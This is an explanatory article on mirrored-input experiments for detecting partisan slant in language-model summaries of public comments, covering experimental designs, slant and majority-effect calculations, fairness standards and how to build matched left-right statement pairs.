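# Mirrored-input experiments for detecting partisan slant in LLM summaries

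## What a mirrored-input experiment tests

A mirrored-input experiment tests whether a language model summarizes left-wing and right-wing statements equally well. The experimenter writes two statements that take opposite sides of one issue but are otherwise as alike as possible, has the model summarize each, and compares the summaries. If the model consistently keeps more of the left-wing statement than the right-wing one across hundreds of such pairs, the most likely cause is the politics of the statements, because almost nothing else about them differs.

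The test matters most where people read a summary in place of the original. In the United States, the main case is notice-and-comment rulemaking, the procedure behind many federal regulations. An agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may submit a written comment, and the agency must consider the comments before it issues the final rule. *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others* (Kim, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) reports that there are more than 4,000 new federal rules a year and that organized campaigns can send an agency tens or hundreds of thousands of similar messages. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, said at a panel covered in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that contractors used to photocopy the comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories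 by hand.

### Which agencies use models on public comments

Language models now do part of that work. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tells commenters that it may use AI to identify substantive comments, separate the arguments in them and sort those arguments by topic. It may also use AI to summarize individual comments, though people still draft the agency's responses. *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal* (Chemnick, 2025) reported on this policy while EPA was hurrying to repeal its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, a subject on which left and right disagree sharply. EPA's Region 8 office goes further, with a pilot in which generative AI summarizes public comments and also prepares draft responses, according to National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026). The same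 article finds that EPA's use of AI lags behind its announcements.

Other agencies have planned, used or retired similar tools. The Department of Transportation's *Part I-AI Use Case Strategic Alignment*, part of its AI strategy for 2026 and 2027, describes a tool that would categorize and synthesize large volumes of comments for staff to review. Lee (2026) reported in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has a generative model judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. The Administration for Children and Families used a model to write first drafts of topic-by-topic summaries but retired the tool in February 2024, according to *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule*, an entry in the federal health department's list of AI projects. Kim and colleagues also mention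 the Department of the Interior's Public Comment Analysis Tool and the Department of Justice's Docketscope, which groups comments by topic and looks for substantive arguments.

A conference abstract, *When “Government-Approved” LLMs Silence Citizen Voices*, counts at least ten agencies that use language models to analyze comments. Fewer may use them to write summaries, because several of the known tools sort comments or label their stance instead. Sorting can also have a partisan slant, but a mirrored test of summaries would not detect it.

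A lopsided summary could also cause an agency legal trouble. The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider the relevant comments they receive on proposed rules. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, cite a federal appeals court's warning that an official who relies on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach that duty. They see a risk that an agency would breach it by giving its comments to a model and approving the output without scrutiny, though they concede that the scope of the rule is far from clear.

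### Why real comments make a poor comparison

If a model summarizes left-wing comments from a real docket (the file of comments on one rule) better than right-wing ones, or the reverse, the difference may not reflect partisan skew, because the two groups of comments differ in much besides politics. On a climate rule, one side might send long technical letters about health while the other sends short, angry notes about fuel prices. A 900-word letter has to lose more than a 90-word note if both are cut to two sentences. An angry note may come out milder simply because summaries tend to have a flat tone. A comment that gives three reasons leaves a summarizer more to report than one that gives none.

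There is evidence that the last of these differences matters. Kim and colleagues rated the writing quality of real comments and found that it predicted how the summaries turned out. The link came from the substance of the argument rather than the mechanics of the writing, since adding spelling and grammar errors to the weaker comments had a negligible effect. So if one side of a docket argues more fully, its summaries will differ from the other side's even when the model has no political lean. Some of that difference may be proper, such as giving more room to a well-supported comment. EPA tells commenters that the process "is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment often informs the agency more than a thousand form letters do.

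An analyst could try to adjust for length, tone and topic after the fact. Adjusting for argument strength is much harder, because raters would have to agree on how strong a political argument is, and their own politics could easily influence their ratings.

It is safer to remove the differences before the model sees the text. Kim and colleagues did this to test the effect of the commenter's identity. They took 182 real comments and gave each one several invented authors, with a name and an occupation in the first line and the name again at the end. Eight models then produced more than 106,000 summaries. The summaries preserved less of a comment's meaning when its author was a street vendor than when the author of the same comment was a financial analyst, so the comment's quality could not explain the gap.

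The same method does not fully work for politics, because a comment's political direction is mostly in its text, not its signature. An experimenter can still attach a party to an unchanged comment. *When “Government-Approved” LLMs Silence Citizen Voices* describes a test that varied the commenter's stated political affiliation, along with age, gender, education and location, and reports that the framing of the summaries shifted with affiliation. This is weak evidence so far, because the abstract presents initial testing and gives no separate figure for the political effect. Changing the label also shows only how a model handles a comment from a declared Republican or Democrat. To learn how the model handles a comment that argues for a right-wing or left-wing position, the experimenter has to change the position and keep everything else the same.

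### A mirrored pair and its summaries

Suppose an agency asks for comments on a $15 minimum wage. Below are two invented statements, each with an invented summary beside it. The statements are a mirrored pair, meaning they take opposite political sides on one issue and are otherwise as alike as possible.

| Side | Comment | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Left | I own a diner with nine employees, and I support the $15 minimum wage. Low wages cost me two workers last year, and each departure cost me $3,000 in training. | A diner owner with nine employees supports the $15 minimum wage. Low wages cost the business two workers last year, at $3,000 each in training. |
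| Right | I own a diner with nine employees, and I oppose the $15 minimum wage. Higher wages cost me two workers last year, and each departure cost me $3,000 in sales. | A diner owner opposes the $15 minimum wage, claiming that higher wages might hurt staffing. |

Each comment is 30 words long, comes from the owner of the same small business, and supports its position with one experience and one sum of money. The summaries differ in three ways that an experimenter would score separately.

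Fidelity is how completely and correctly a summary conveys a statement. The summary of the left-wing comment keeps almost everything. The summary of the right-wing comment omits the size of the business, the two workers and the $3,000, and replaces a specific loss with the vague phrase "hurt staffing". An official who read only the summaries would conclude that the opponent, unlike the supporter, had expressed a worry without giving evidence.

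Hedging is wording that weakens or distances a claim where the source had none. The opponent wrote that higher wages led to the loss of two workers. In the summary, the opponent is "claiming" that higher wages "might" do harm, while the supporter's account is stated as fact, although nobody has checked either account. An agency could reasonably want both claims hedged, but hedging only the opponent's is suspect.

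Emphasis is the space, position and detail that a summary gives to one side. Here the supporter gets 25 words and the opponent 15. Some of that gap reflects the loss of fidelity, since the missing figures would have added words. But a single summary of both comments might report each one correctly and still be uneven in emphasis, if it opens with the supporter's story and leaves the opponent for a subordinate clause at the end.

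### When a difference counts as slant

One pair like this is very weak evidence of slant, because the same model might drop the supporter's figures on the next run. Slant here means a difference in how summaries treat the two sides that still favors the same side when the inputs are mirrored.

The last condition matters most, and it is easiest to see with a group of comments. Suppose there are ten comments on the wage proposal, seven in favor and three against, and a summary keeps 80% of the supporters' points and 50% of the opponents'. Either a slant to the left or a tendency to give more room to the larger group could produce these figures. To distinguish them, the experimenter builds a mirrored corpus, which replaces each comment with its opposite-side twin, so that seven comments oppose the proposal and three support it. If the summary of the mirrored corpus keeps 80% of the opponents'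 points and 50% of the supporters', the model was favoring the majority. If it still keeps a larger share of the supporters' points, even though they are now the minority, the model is slanted toward them. Both tendencies can also occur together, in which case the supporters' lead would shrink in the mirrored corpus without vanishing.

Unlike slant, random error falls on either side by chance and tends to cancel out over many runs. Such error is common. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which is developing a comment-review tool for environmental reviews, lists inconsistent results among the faults of simple chat-style use of models. Experimenters therefore summarize the same input several times and measure how much the scores vary, which gives the noise floor that a supposed slant has to exceed. Some nonpolitical errors are systematic, however. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary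 Summaries* (2025) describes the "lost-in-the-middle" problem, a known weakness of language models, which use material unevenly depending on where it appears in a long input. If the right-wing comments happen to be in the middle, they will be at a disadvantage on every run, so the experimenter has to change the order of the comments, because more runs in the same order won't remove the error.

Favoring the majority differs from partisan slant in that the favored side changes when the majority does. It can still be unfair, since minority viewpoints are often underrepresented in model-written summaries, as Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) note in *Position*, and the minority may be on the left or the right.

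A model's own answers to political questions don't show how faithfully it summarizes other people's views. A model that endorses a $15 wage when asked its opinion may still summarize an opponent faithfully, and one that declines to give an opinion may still distort what the opponent said. People often confuse a model's opinions with the slant of its summaries. In Government Executive, J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen worries about officials using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, because critics have faulted it for racist comments and for replies that match Musk's views. Those criticisms are a good reason to test Grok's summaries, but they don't establish whether the summaries are slanted. The same article mentions an executive order that directs agencies to buy "ideologically neutral" AI. A vendor could show in response that its model gives balanced answers to a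 political questionnaire, but that wouldn't establish whether the model summarizes the two diner owners alike.

### What the result can establish

A gap between matched inputs that exceeds the noise floor and persists after mirroring shows that the summarizer treats the two sides unequally. "Summarizer" here means the model together with its prompt and settings, and the finding applies only to that combination. Kim and colleagues tested general-purpose models as vendors supply them, because outside researchers have no access to systems such as Docketscope. Their results, like those of a mirrored experiment on the same models, may not hold for an agency's customized version, which might do better or worse. There also appears to be no published study that swaps matched citizen statements and then compares fidelity, hedging and emphasis in actual summaries, so most of the available evidence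 comes from related tasks, such as rewriting posts or summarizing tweets and news.

The experiment alone does not show why the model summarizes as it does. Its initial training text, the later training that shaped how it responds, or a stray word in the prompt could each produce the diner summaries above, with identical scores. To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to vary them one at a time. They can do this fairly easily with the prompt, but outsiders would find it nearly impossible with the training.

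The experiment also does not show that the summaries swayed anybody. To test that, researchers would have to give the summaries to readers and see whether their judgments changed. Much would depend on how an office uses the summaries. EPA maintains that it still bases its responses on the comments themselves, and if its staff do go back to them, they have a chance to find the opponent's two lost workers. Staff would have hardly any chance to do so under the Department of Government Efficiency's plan for cutting federal regulations, which, as Ascher and Lewis note, allowed 0.01 seconds of human review per comment.

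## Choosing what to swap and what to hold fixed

To test whether a summarizer treats the two sides differently, an experimenter changes the political side of one part of the input and holds the rest fixed. The change can apply to one statement in a set, every statement in the set, or only a politician's name. An easier option is to swap nothing and give the summarizer a set with equal numbers of statements from each side. A gap between the two sides means something different in each design.

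| Design | What changes between runs | What a gap can show |
|---|---|---|
| One statement swapped in a fixed set | One statement becomes its opposite-side twin | Whether that statement fares better on the left or the right, among those particular neighbors |
| Mirrored corpus | Every statement becomes its twin, so a 7:3 left majority becomes a 7:3 right majority | Slant, separately from any favor toward the majority |
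| Balanced corpus | Nothing, since each side supplies equal numbers | That one side comes out ahead, for political or other reasons |
| Name swap | One politician's name replaces another's | Whether the summarizer handles the two politicians differently |

### Swapping one statement inside a fixed set

Suppose ten people comment on the $15 minimum wage. The experimenter keeps nine comments fixed, six for the increase and three against. The tenth comes from the diner owner, who supports the increase in one version of the set and opposes it in the other. The model summarizes each version, and the experimenter compares how the two summaries cover the diner owner's comment. This design needs only one mirrored pair of comments. It also resembles how an agency might use a model, to condense many comments together. Kim and colleagues gave their models one comment at a time, and they list the lack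 of batches as a limitation of their study.

But the swap also changes how many allies the commenter has, since the supporter joins six people who agree and the opponent joins only three. If the summarizer reduces the larger group to "most commenters favor the increase", the supporter's two lost workers may be left out because seven people are sharing one sentence, while the opponent may get a whole sentence. An analyst could easily mistake this effect of group size for a slant to the right.

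The experimenter can remove the crowding by reversing the nine background comments too, though this means mirroring the whole set. The comparison is then between the supporter among six other supporters and the opponent among six other opponents.

### Mirroring the whole corpus

In a larger invented corpus, 70% of the statements are left-wing, but 80% of the points in the summarizer's output come from the left. An analyst who saw only this result would probably conclude that the summarizer amplifies majorities.

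The experimenter then mirrors the corpus, so that the left makes 30% of the statements, and the new summary gives the left 40% of the points. The right, now the majority, made 70% of the statements but received only 60% of the points. In both runs, the left's share of the summary was ten percentage points higher than its share of the corpus, whether it was the majority or the minority.

Two short calculations separate the possible causes. Slant is the left's average share across the two summaries, minus one half:

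Slant = (0.80 + 0.40)/2 − 0.50 = 0.10

The reasoning is that a summarizer with no political lean may still favor majorities, but whatever the left gains from this as the majority it loses as the minority. Its average share must therefore be 50%, and any excess is slant. The majority effect comes from the difference between the two summaries instead. The left's share of the input fell from 0.70 to 0.30, and half of that drop is 0.20. A summarizer that simply followed the input would show the same drop in its summaries, so the majority effect is whatever exceeds it:

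Majority effect = (0.80 − 0.40)/2 − 0.20 = 0

All ten points are slant. The first summary could not have revealed this, because very different summarizers can produce it:

| Left share, 70% left input | Left share, 30% left input | Slant | Majority effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 30% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The majority effect can also be negative. A summarizer that gave the left 60% and then 40% would have no slant but a majority effect of −0.10, because it favors whichever side is smaller.

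The calculation assumes that slant adds the same amount to the left's share whether the left is ahead or behind, which may be wrong. A summarizer could help the left only when the left is outnumbered, and two summaries can't reveal this because they provide just enough information to solve for two unknowns. A third run with a 50:50 version of the corpus can test the assumption. If the slant is 0.10, the left should get about 60% of that summary. Very lopsided corpora are a poor choice because a side with 95% of the input can't gain ten percentage points, so much of a slant in its favor would not show.

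Majority effects occur in practice, though the clearest evidence comes from product reviews. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, had models summarize sets of eight Amazon reviews and compared mostly negative sets with mostly positive ones. They estimated how likely each review was to support a sentence in the summary, then compared negative and positive reviews with the average. With Llama2-70b, the majority side had the advantage in both cases. When negative reviews dominated, they were 0.023 above average and positive ones were 0.034 below. When positive reviews dominated, they were 0.012 above average and negative ones were 0.049 below.

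GPT-3.5's summaries, by contrast, favored negative reviews in both kinds of set, but the gap between negative and positive reviews shrank from 0.107 to 0.022 once positive reviews dominated. The same arithmetic as above gives a lean toward negative reviews of about 0.065 and a majority effect of about 0.043. For Llama2-70b, the lean is close to zero and the majority effect is about 0.059. These figures are rough because the two kinds of set contained different reviews rather than mirrored versions of the same ones. Some of GPT-3.5's apparent lean might arise because unhappy customers write about more specific faults.

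Li and colleagues warn that a lopsided collection can mislead researchers about which side a model favors. They addressed this by sampling equal numbers of sets dominated by each side. That is a reasonable substitute when nobody can write mirrored twins, but it leaves the other differences between the sides in place. A true mirrored corpus removes those differences but requires writing a believable twin for every statement.

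### Feeding a balanced corpus

To use a balanced corpus, the experimenter collects existing texts instead of writing new ones, keeps equal numbers from each side, and checks whether the summary covers the sides equally. *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization* (2024) did this with social media posts from different dialect groups. Because each group supplied the same number of posts, the study counted a summary as fair when it represented the groups equally. Other researchers have done the same with left-wing and right-wing news.

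Using equal numbers from each side rules out the majority effect as an explanation for a gap, but the two sides can still differ in other ways, such as length. In one of the news collections that Li and colleagues used, articles averaged 240 words, and those supporting a claim differed in length from those opposing it by an average of 35 words. In their political tweets, which averaged 34 words, the difference was 3 words.

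One side's fifty comments may also be better argued than the other's, which can produce a gap without any political lean. If a campaign wrote most of one side's comments from a template, those fifty comments contain perhaps four distinct points, and a good summary will give that side less space.

The political labels may also be inaccurate for individual articles. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) labels each news article by its publisher's political rating and acknowledges that this adds noise. A plain report of a court ruling counts as right-wing if a right-leaning outlet ran it. A set of articles can therefore have balanced labels even if most of the openly partisan writing comes from one side.

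Researchers can look for such differences before they run the summarizer. Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018), in *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, did so with tweets about the 2016 US presidential election. They counted the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in each tweet, and measured how much of its wording also appeared in summaries that people had compiled. Pro-Republican, pro-Democratic and neutral tweets scored about equally well on both measures. Checks like these make it more believable that a comparison is balanced, but they cover only what researchers thought to measure, and a noun count, for example, is weak evidence of an argument's quality.

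These differences can hide a slant as well as create the appearance of one. If the right-wing comments in a balanced corpus are better argued and the summarizer leans left, the two influences could cancel, and the summary would look fair. An even result therefore doesn't show that the summarizer is unbiased. A balanced corpus is still a sensible first screen, especially because it uses comments that people really wrote. If the summary treats the two sides unequally, that is a reason to build a mirrored corpus on the same issue.

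### Swapping only a politician's name

Swapping a name is easy to automate, so experiments can be very large. In *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, Zhou and Tan (2023) used news articles from 2020 and 2021, including 157,648 that mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden and 85,952 that mentioned Biden but not Trump. They replaced each man's name with the other's throughout, then had the same program summarize both versions. As a check, they also substituted Barack Obama and George W. Bush. The two versions of an article differed only in the name, so the article's topic, length or tone could not by itself explain a difference between the summaries.

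Zhou and Tan tested four summarization programs. PreSumm builds a summary by picking out existing sentences, while Pegasus, BART and ProphetNet write new ones. Zhou and Tan compared how often certain words appeared in the paired summaries, adjusted for length, and used paired t-tests to check whether the differences could be due to chance. The three programs that write new sentences tended to name Trump less often than the other presidents when their names were swapped into the same article. They were also less likely to use the word "administration" in his summaries, as if he governed alone. Most of the programs associated Biden more closely with the title "Vice President", even in articles from 2021, when he was president. The summaries differed most when the article centered on the politician, such as articles about impeachment for Trump and infrastructure for Biden.

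These differences were consistent, but they may have been small. The paper shows their direction and statistical significance but leaves their size to the released code. With more than 100,000 pairs, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. It is also unclear whom the differences favored. If an article attacks Trump, a summary that names him less often arguably helps him. Zhou and Tan reject the interpretation that the summaries were anti-Trump or anti-conservative, and they deliberately leave open what an ideal summarizer would do with the two versions.

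The findings are now mainly of historical interest. All four programs predate GPT-3, which Zhou and Tan left out because they began their study before they had access to it. The three programs that write new sentences learned to summarize from news published between 2007 and 2015. Biden was vice president for most of that period, so old training data may explain the stray title better than political lean does. Current general-purpose models could behave quite differently.

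A more lasting problem with the design is that changing a name can make a text false. One altered article led to a summary that mentioned a book called "Biden: The Art of the Deal". Another summary described Biden's second impeachment trial, and a third gave Trump the wife and infant daughter whom Biden lost in a car accident in 1972. The older programs mostly repeated these errors. A model that has more information about the two men might correct, hedge or omit the false claim, and the experimenter would then record a difference that came from that information rather than slant. Such differences need not cancel out. If articles about Trump contain more facts that could be true only of him, the swap will produce more false statements about Biden than about Trump.

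An experimenter can reduce the problem by using only events that could have involved either politician, such as Zhou and Tan's examples of signing a bill and meeting a world leader. Using invented politicians identified only by party would be even safer. Even then, the swap tests how a summarizer handles politicians and reveals little about how it handles political positions, because a comment that opposes a carbon tax remains right-wing whichever president it mentions.

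An identity swap, such as a name swap, changes who is speaking or whom the text is about and keeps the argument, while a content swap, such as the diner pair, changes the argument and keeps the speaker. Kim and colleagues used identity swaps to vary occupation, race and gender. Only occupation had a consistent effect, and it was small. The street vendors' summaries were about 1% less similar in meaning to the original comments than the financial analysts' were, and their reading level was 0.7 school grades lower. Gender made no difference, and the apparent effects of race depended on the particular name, so a study that used only "Hung Nguyen" as its Asian name would have reached a different conclusion from one that used "Thuy Kim". Similarly, the result of a content swap with a single wording per issue may depend on that wording. Identity labels can also clash with the text, much as a politician's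 name can. In one extreme case, the "comment" was the text of an official notice. A model summarized it properly when no author was named, but when it carried a street vendor's name, the model reported that she had given no substantive feedback, perhaps because it did not treat the notice as her own words.

### Equal or proportional coverage

To call a summary unfair, a researcher needs a standard for how much coverage each side should get. Equal representation gives each side the same share of the summary, however many statements it supplied, while proportional representation gives each side the share it had in the input. Dash and colleagues define both but endorse neither, because different uses may call for different kinds of fairness. *Fairness for Whom?* (2021) presents the same two standards. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) calls them equal fairness and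 ratio fairness, and also lets users set their own target.

The two standards can lead to opposite conclusions about the same summary. Dash and colleagues had several older programs summarize 4,037 tweets about Claritin, an allergy drug, by selecting 50 of them. Women had written 62% of the tweets and men 38%. The program SumBasic selected 27 tweets by women and 23 by men. That is too few tweets by women under the proportional standard, which requires 31, and too many under the equal standard, which requires 25. The choice mattered to readers because the women criticized the drug much more than the men did.

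Dash and colleagues also applied a looser form of the proportional standard, which US regulators use to detect discrimination in hiring. It counts a group as under-represented if its selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. SumBasic selected about 1.1% of the women's tweets and 1.5% of the men's, a ratio of roughly 72%, so women were under-represented by this test too.

The standards also disagreed on a political example. Of the tweets about the 2016 election, 62% were pro-Republican, 31% pro-Democratic and 7% neutral. A program called ClusterRank produced a 50-tweet summary with shares of 64%, 30% and 6%, which is about as proportional as a summary of that length can be. It failed the equal standard badly because it had more than twice as many pro-Republican tweets as pro-Democratic ones.

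Mirroring avoids much of this dispute because the estimate of slant is the same under either standard. In the invented example, the left received 80% of one summary and 40% of the other. The proportional standard entitles it to 70% and 30%, so it was ten points over both times. The equal standard entitles it to 50% each time, so it was thirty points over in the first summary and ten points under in the second, which also averages to ten points over. Two researchers who disagree about how much space a majority deserves can therefore still agree that this summarizer leans left. Only the majority effect depends on the standard, and it is zero under the proportional standard and 0.20 under the equal one.

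When a corpus is split evenly between two sides, equal and proportional representation both require giving each side half of the summary. When the split is uneven, they require different shares, and a summarizer can't fully satisfy both. Huang and colleagues describe a similar trade-off among the models they tested, in which models that scored well on the proportional measure were less fair on another.

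Li and colleagues object to the proportional standard because it ignores repetition, and the same objection applies to the equal standard. Suppose seven people support the wage increase for the same reason, while three oppose it for three different reasons. A summary can report the supporters' reason in one sentence but needs three for the opponents' reasons. That summary covers everyone's views, but under both standards it would be unfair to the supporters because 75% of its sentences go to the opponents.

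Li and colleagues propose a standard called equal coverage, under which a statement from either side should be equally likely to support a given sentence of the summary. The wage summary passes because each of the ten comments supports one of its four sentences. They also tested the standard on 25 summaries of product reviews for which equal coverage and proportional representation gave different verdicts. Human ratings of fairness matched equal coverage 17 times and proportional representation 8 times. This is a small test on an unpolitical subject, but the idea suits rulemaking, where an agency weighs arguments instead of counting comments. Whichever standard the experimenter chooses, a mirrored corpus helps avoid mistaking the effect of repetition for slant, because the mirrored comments repeat each other just as the originals did. In the mirrored set, the seven opponents share one reason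 and the three supporters each give a different one.

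## Writing mirrored statements and checking that they match

A mirrored experiment depends on how well the twins match. If the right-wing twins are vaguer or less plausible than the left-wing ones, a summarizer may treat them worse for that reason alone, and the experimenter will record the difference as slant. The work goes in this order:

1. Choose issues on which the left and the right hold recognizably opposite positions.
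2. Collect real statements on those issues or generate new ones.
3. Write an opposite-side twin for each statement.
4. Test that the twin takes the opposite position.
5. Test that nothing else changed that could affect a summary.
6. Rewrite or discard the pairs that fail.

Experimenters have to discard mismatched pairs before running the summarizer on any pairs. If they discard pairs after reading the summaries, they can easily remove inconvenient results without meaning to.

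### Choosing the issues

The left generally supports raising the minimum wage, and the right opposes it. If every issue in the set followed this pattern, a summarizer that simply handled support better than opposition would seem to lean left. The set therefore needs about as many proposals that the right favors, such as a tax cut or a border wall.

The mix of topics matters too. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training, to score thousands of political statements. Left-leaning statements scored higher on climate, energy and labor unions, while right-leaning ones scored higher on taxes. These were ratings rather than summaries, but they suggest that a test limited to climate and unions could give a different result from one limited to taxes.

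### Generating pairs: TwinViews-13k

The statements in that study came from TwinViews-13k, a dataset of 13,855 left-right pairs. Fulay and colleagues created it because large sets of political statements matched by topic were scarce. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, for 50 pairs at a time, each with a topic label. Other researchers have since built on the dataset, for example to make one called PublicViews.

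Some pairs are close to ideal. One left-leaning statement is "Increase regulations on businesses to protect consumers and the environment", and its right-leaning counterpart is "Reduce regulations on businesses to promote innovation and economic growth". Each has ten words, one demand and two benefits. Other pairs share little more than a topic. In a pair on clean energy, the left-leaning statement praises investment in the technology and the right-leaning one criticizes government subsidies for it, so somebody who likes private investment could agree with both.

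Two of the researchers read random samples and found no statement that lacked a political position or had the wrong one for its side. They also had two models classify statements as liberal or conservative. Gemma-2B-instruct, a small Google model, classified the whole dataset and on average gave left-leaning statements an 81% probability of being liberal, but right-leaning statements only a 65% probability of being conservative. An OpenAI model showed a smaller gap in the same direction on a sample of 300 pairs. The right-leaning statements may be milder than the left-leaning ones, or the models may be worse at recognizing conservative views.

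The researchers inspected the least certain cases and found one possible cause. A few statements expressed one side's view in the other side's style. For example, a call for parents to be free to choose early education that fits their values expressed a conservative position on school choice in language more typical of the left.

These audits tested the direction of the statements but not whether their style matched. Fulay and colleagues write that they told the model to keep style and length similar, but the prompt they published contains no such instruction. They also concede they can't entirely rule out a systematic difference in style. Anyone who uses the pairs to test a summarizer should check for such a difference.

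The statements in TwinViews are also very short. A summarizer has almost nothing to leave out of a ten-word statement, so testing fidelity on single statements would reveal little. TwinViews is more useful as a source of positions for writing longer comments, or as a large collection for a model to summarize together.

### Editing real comments

Real comments contain the anecdotes, figures and digressions that a summarizer has to choose among. An experimenter can make a mirrored pair from a real comment by reversing its position and keeping most of that material. This takes longer than generating both texts, and it pairs an original with an imitation. If all the originals come from the left, any awkwardness from the rewriting will affect only the right-wing texts.

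It is better to start with equal numbers of comments from each side and rewrite each comment to argue for the other side. The invented figures below show the share of points that summaries keep from each kind of text.

| Who wrote the original | Text argues for the left | Text argues for the right |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing commenters | 80% (original) | 65% (rewritten) |
| Right-wing commenters | 70% (rewritten) | 65% (original) |

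Comparing only the originals gives a gap of 15 percentage points. Only ten of those points are linked to the position argued, since texts that argue for the left average 75% and texts that argue for the right average 65%. The other five are linked to the original commenter's politics, since texts that began with left-wing commenters average 72.5% and the rest average 67.5%. Perhaps the left-wing commenters in this sample wrote more clearly, and their texts stayed clearer after rewriting. Any loss from rewriting cancels out if it is equal in both directions, because each average combines one original and one rewritten group.

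Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, found a leftover gap of this kind in a different task. For each of 18 candidates in the 2023 Swiss national elections, they trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the candidate's yes-or-no answers to 48 policy questions from a voting-advice website. Each copy then predicted the candidate's answers to 12 more questions. Predictions for left-wing candidates had higher F1 scores than those for right-wing candidates. The F1 score combines the share of each kind of answer that a model correctly identifies with how often it is right when it gives that answer.

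The researchers then reversed every answer and trained the models again. If the gap had come only from the model's political lean, the right-wing candidates, who now had left-wing answers, should have become nearly as predictable as the left-wing candidates had been. They became more predictable, but by less than that. The left-wing candidates, who now had right-wing answers, fell to about the level where the right-wing candidates had started.

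Berdoz and colleagues suggest that left-leaning sets of preferences may be intrinsically easier to model. Reversing the right-wing candidates' answers made those answers left-wing, but these candidates did not gain the full advantage that left-wing candidates had. If the suggestion is right, part of that advantage must therefore come from how a left-wing candidate's answers fit together. Chance may also have contributed, because there were only 18 candidates and 12 test questions for each.

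Either way, the reversal kept each candidate's pattern of agreement and disagreement, and it may have produced combinations of views that no real candidate holds. It also turned somebody who mostly answered yes into somebody who mostly answered no. A rewritten comment can likewise keep some of its original author's traits and acquire others that no real opponent has, so an experimenter shouldn't attribute everything that changes after a flip to politics.

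### Checking that the position changed

A twin that fails to change sides is especially harmful in a mirrored corpus because it adds a comment to the side that was supposed to lose one. Such failures happen even with capable models. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) tested how much speeches from parliamentary debates influenced a model that was predicting politicians' votes. They had Llama 3 70B reverse the speeches, using only the arguments and information in each original. Three volunteers read one randomly chosen reversed speech for each of 47 proposals, and for 43 of these speeches a majority agreed that the position had been reversed. Agreement among the volunteers was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.800 (the measure allows for chance agreement, and 1 means complete agreement).

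Four failures in 47 is about 9%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 20%. That failure rate may be tolerable when a model reads several speeches before each vote, but in a mirrored experiment it is safer to check every twin.

The volunteers judged only the direction of the speeches, but in one published example the certainty of the claims and the quality of the English changed too. In the original, a politician states that a law on repairing products "will increase competition" and save people money. The reversed speech calls the aims commendable, then warns that the law "may stifle competition" and that small firms "might struggle". A summarizer that reproduced both speeches faithfully would seem to hedge only the opponent's case. The original is a clumsy machine translation, while the reversed speech is in fluent English. Kreutner and colleagues acknowledge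 that differences in style, such as length, may have affected their results.

The evidence for relying on a model to check mirrored statements is poor, though doing so would save time. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had five models rewrite texts so that the correct label changed, for example from a positive film review to a negative one, and then compared the verdicts of 15 models with those of 90 people. The models that most often came closest to the human verdicts were unrelated to the one that did the rewriting and had no extra training on the task. Even with the best choice of model, the success rate measured for the rewrites differed from the human figure by about 23 percentage points on average.

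Of the study's three tasks, rewriting film reviews is probably the closest to reversing a political position. People judged that between 42% and 73% of the rewritten reviews had really changed, depending on the model and method, and the checking models usually counted more successes than people did. A political experiment that relied on such a model could accept many faulty mirrored statements. However, the study's tasks were not political, and a plain statement of support or opposition should be easier to classify than a lukewarm review. A sensible compromise is to have a model from a different developer remove the obvious failures and have people from both political sides read the rest.

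### Whether grammar alone matters

The quickest way to write a mirrored statement is to add "not", but the two statements then differ in grammar as well as position. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, tested how much such differences in grammar matter. They reversed each of 239 policy statements from voting-advice websites in two ways, by adding "not" and by using an opposite word. They also produced up to four versions that changed the grammar but kept the meaning, such as turning "organizers should request a certificate" into "it is a certificate that organizers should request". Four small models then rated their agreement with each version 30 times, on a scale from 1 to 7.

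Changing only the grammar typically moved ratings by half a point to slightly over one point. For Gemma 3 4B, the shifts ranged from 0.63 to 1.23 points, while repeated runs of the same statement differed by only 0.24 to 0.42. In the smaller models, a change of grammar sometimes turned agreement into disagreement, but in the two larger ones this happened too rarely to analyze. Negations and opposite words caused more trouble, because the models sometimes failed to reverse their ratings when the meaning reversed.

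The study measured what the models agreed with, not which position they attributed to somebody else. It therefore doesn't show that grammar causes stance flips, in which a summary gives a speaker the opposite of the position they took. Larger models were also steadier, so the best current ones may be less sensitive to grammar. Still, the precaution takes little effort, so twins should have the same sentence structure, with "oppose" in place of "support" where possible, and any negations should occur equally often on both sides.

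### Other differences that can look like slant

Many problems are already present in the statements before the summarizer runs, though comment order and prompt wording can also distort the comparison.

Length is the easiest property to check because a program can count the words. The experimenter should compare average lengths across the whole set as well as lengths within each pair. Three extra words hardly matter in one pair, but they do matter if nearly every right-wing statement has them.

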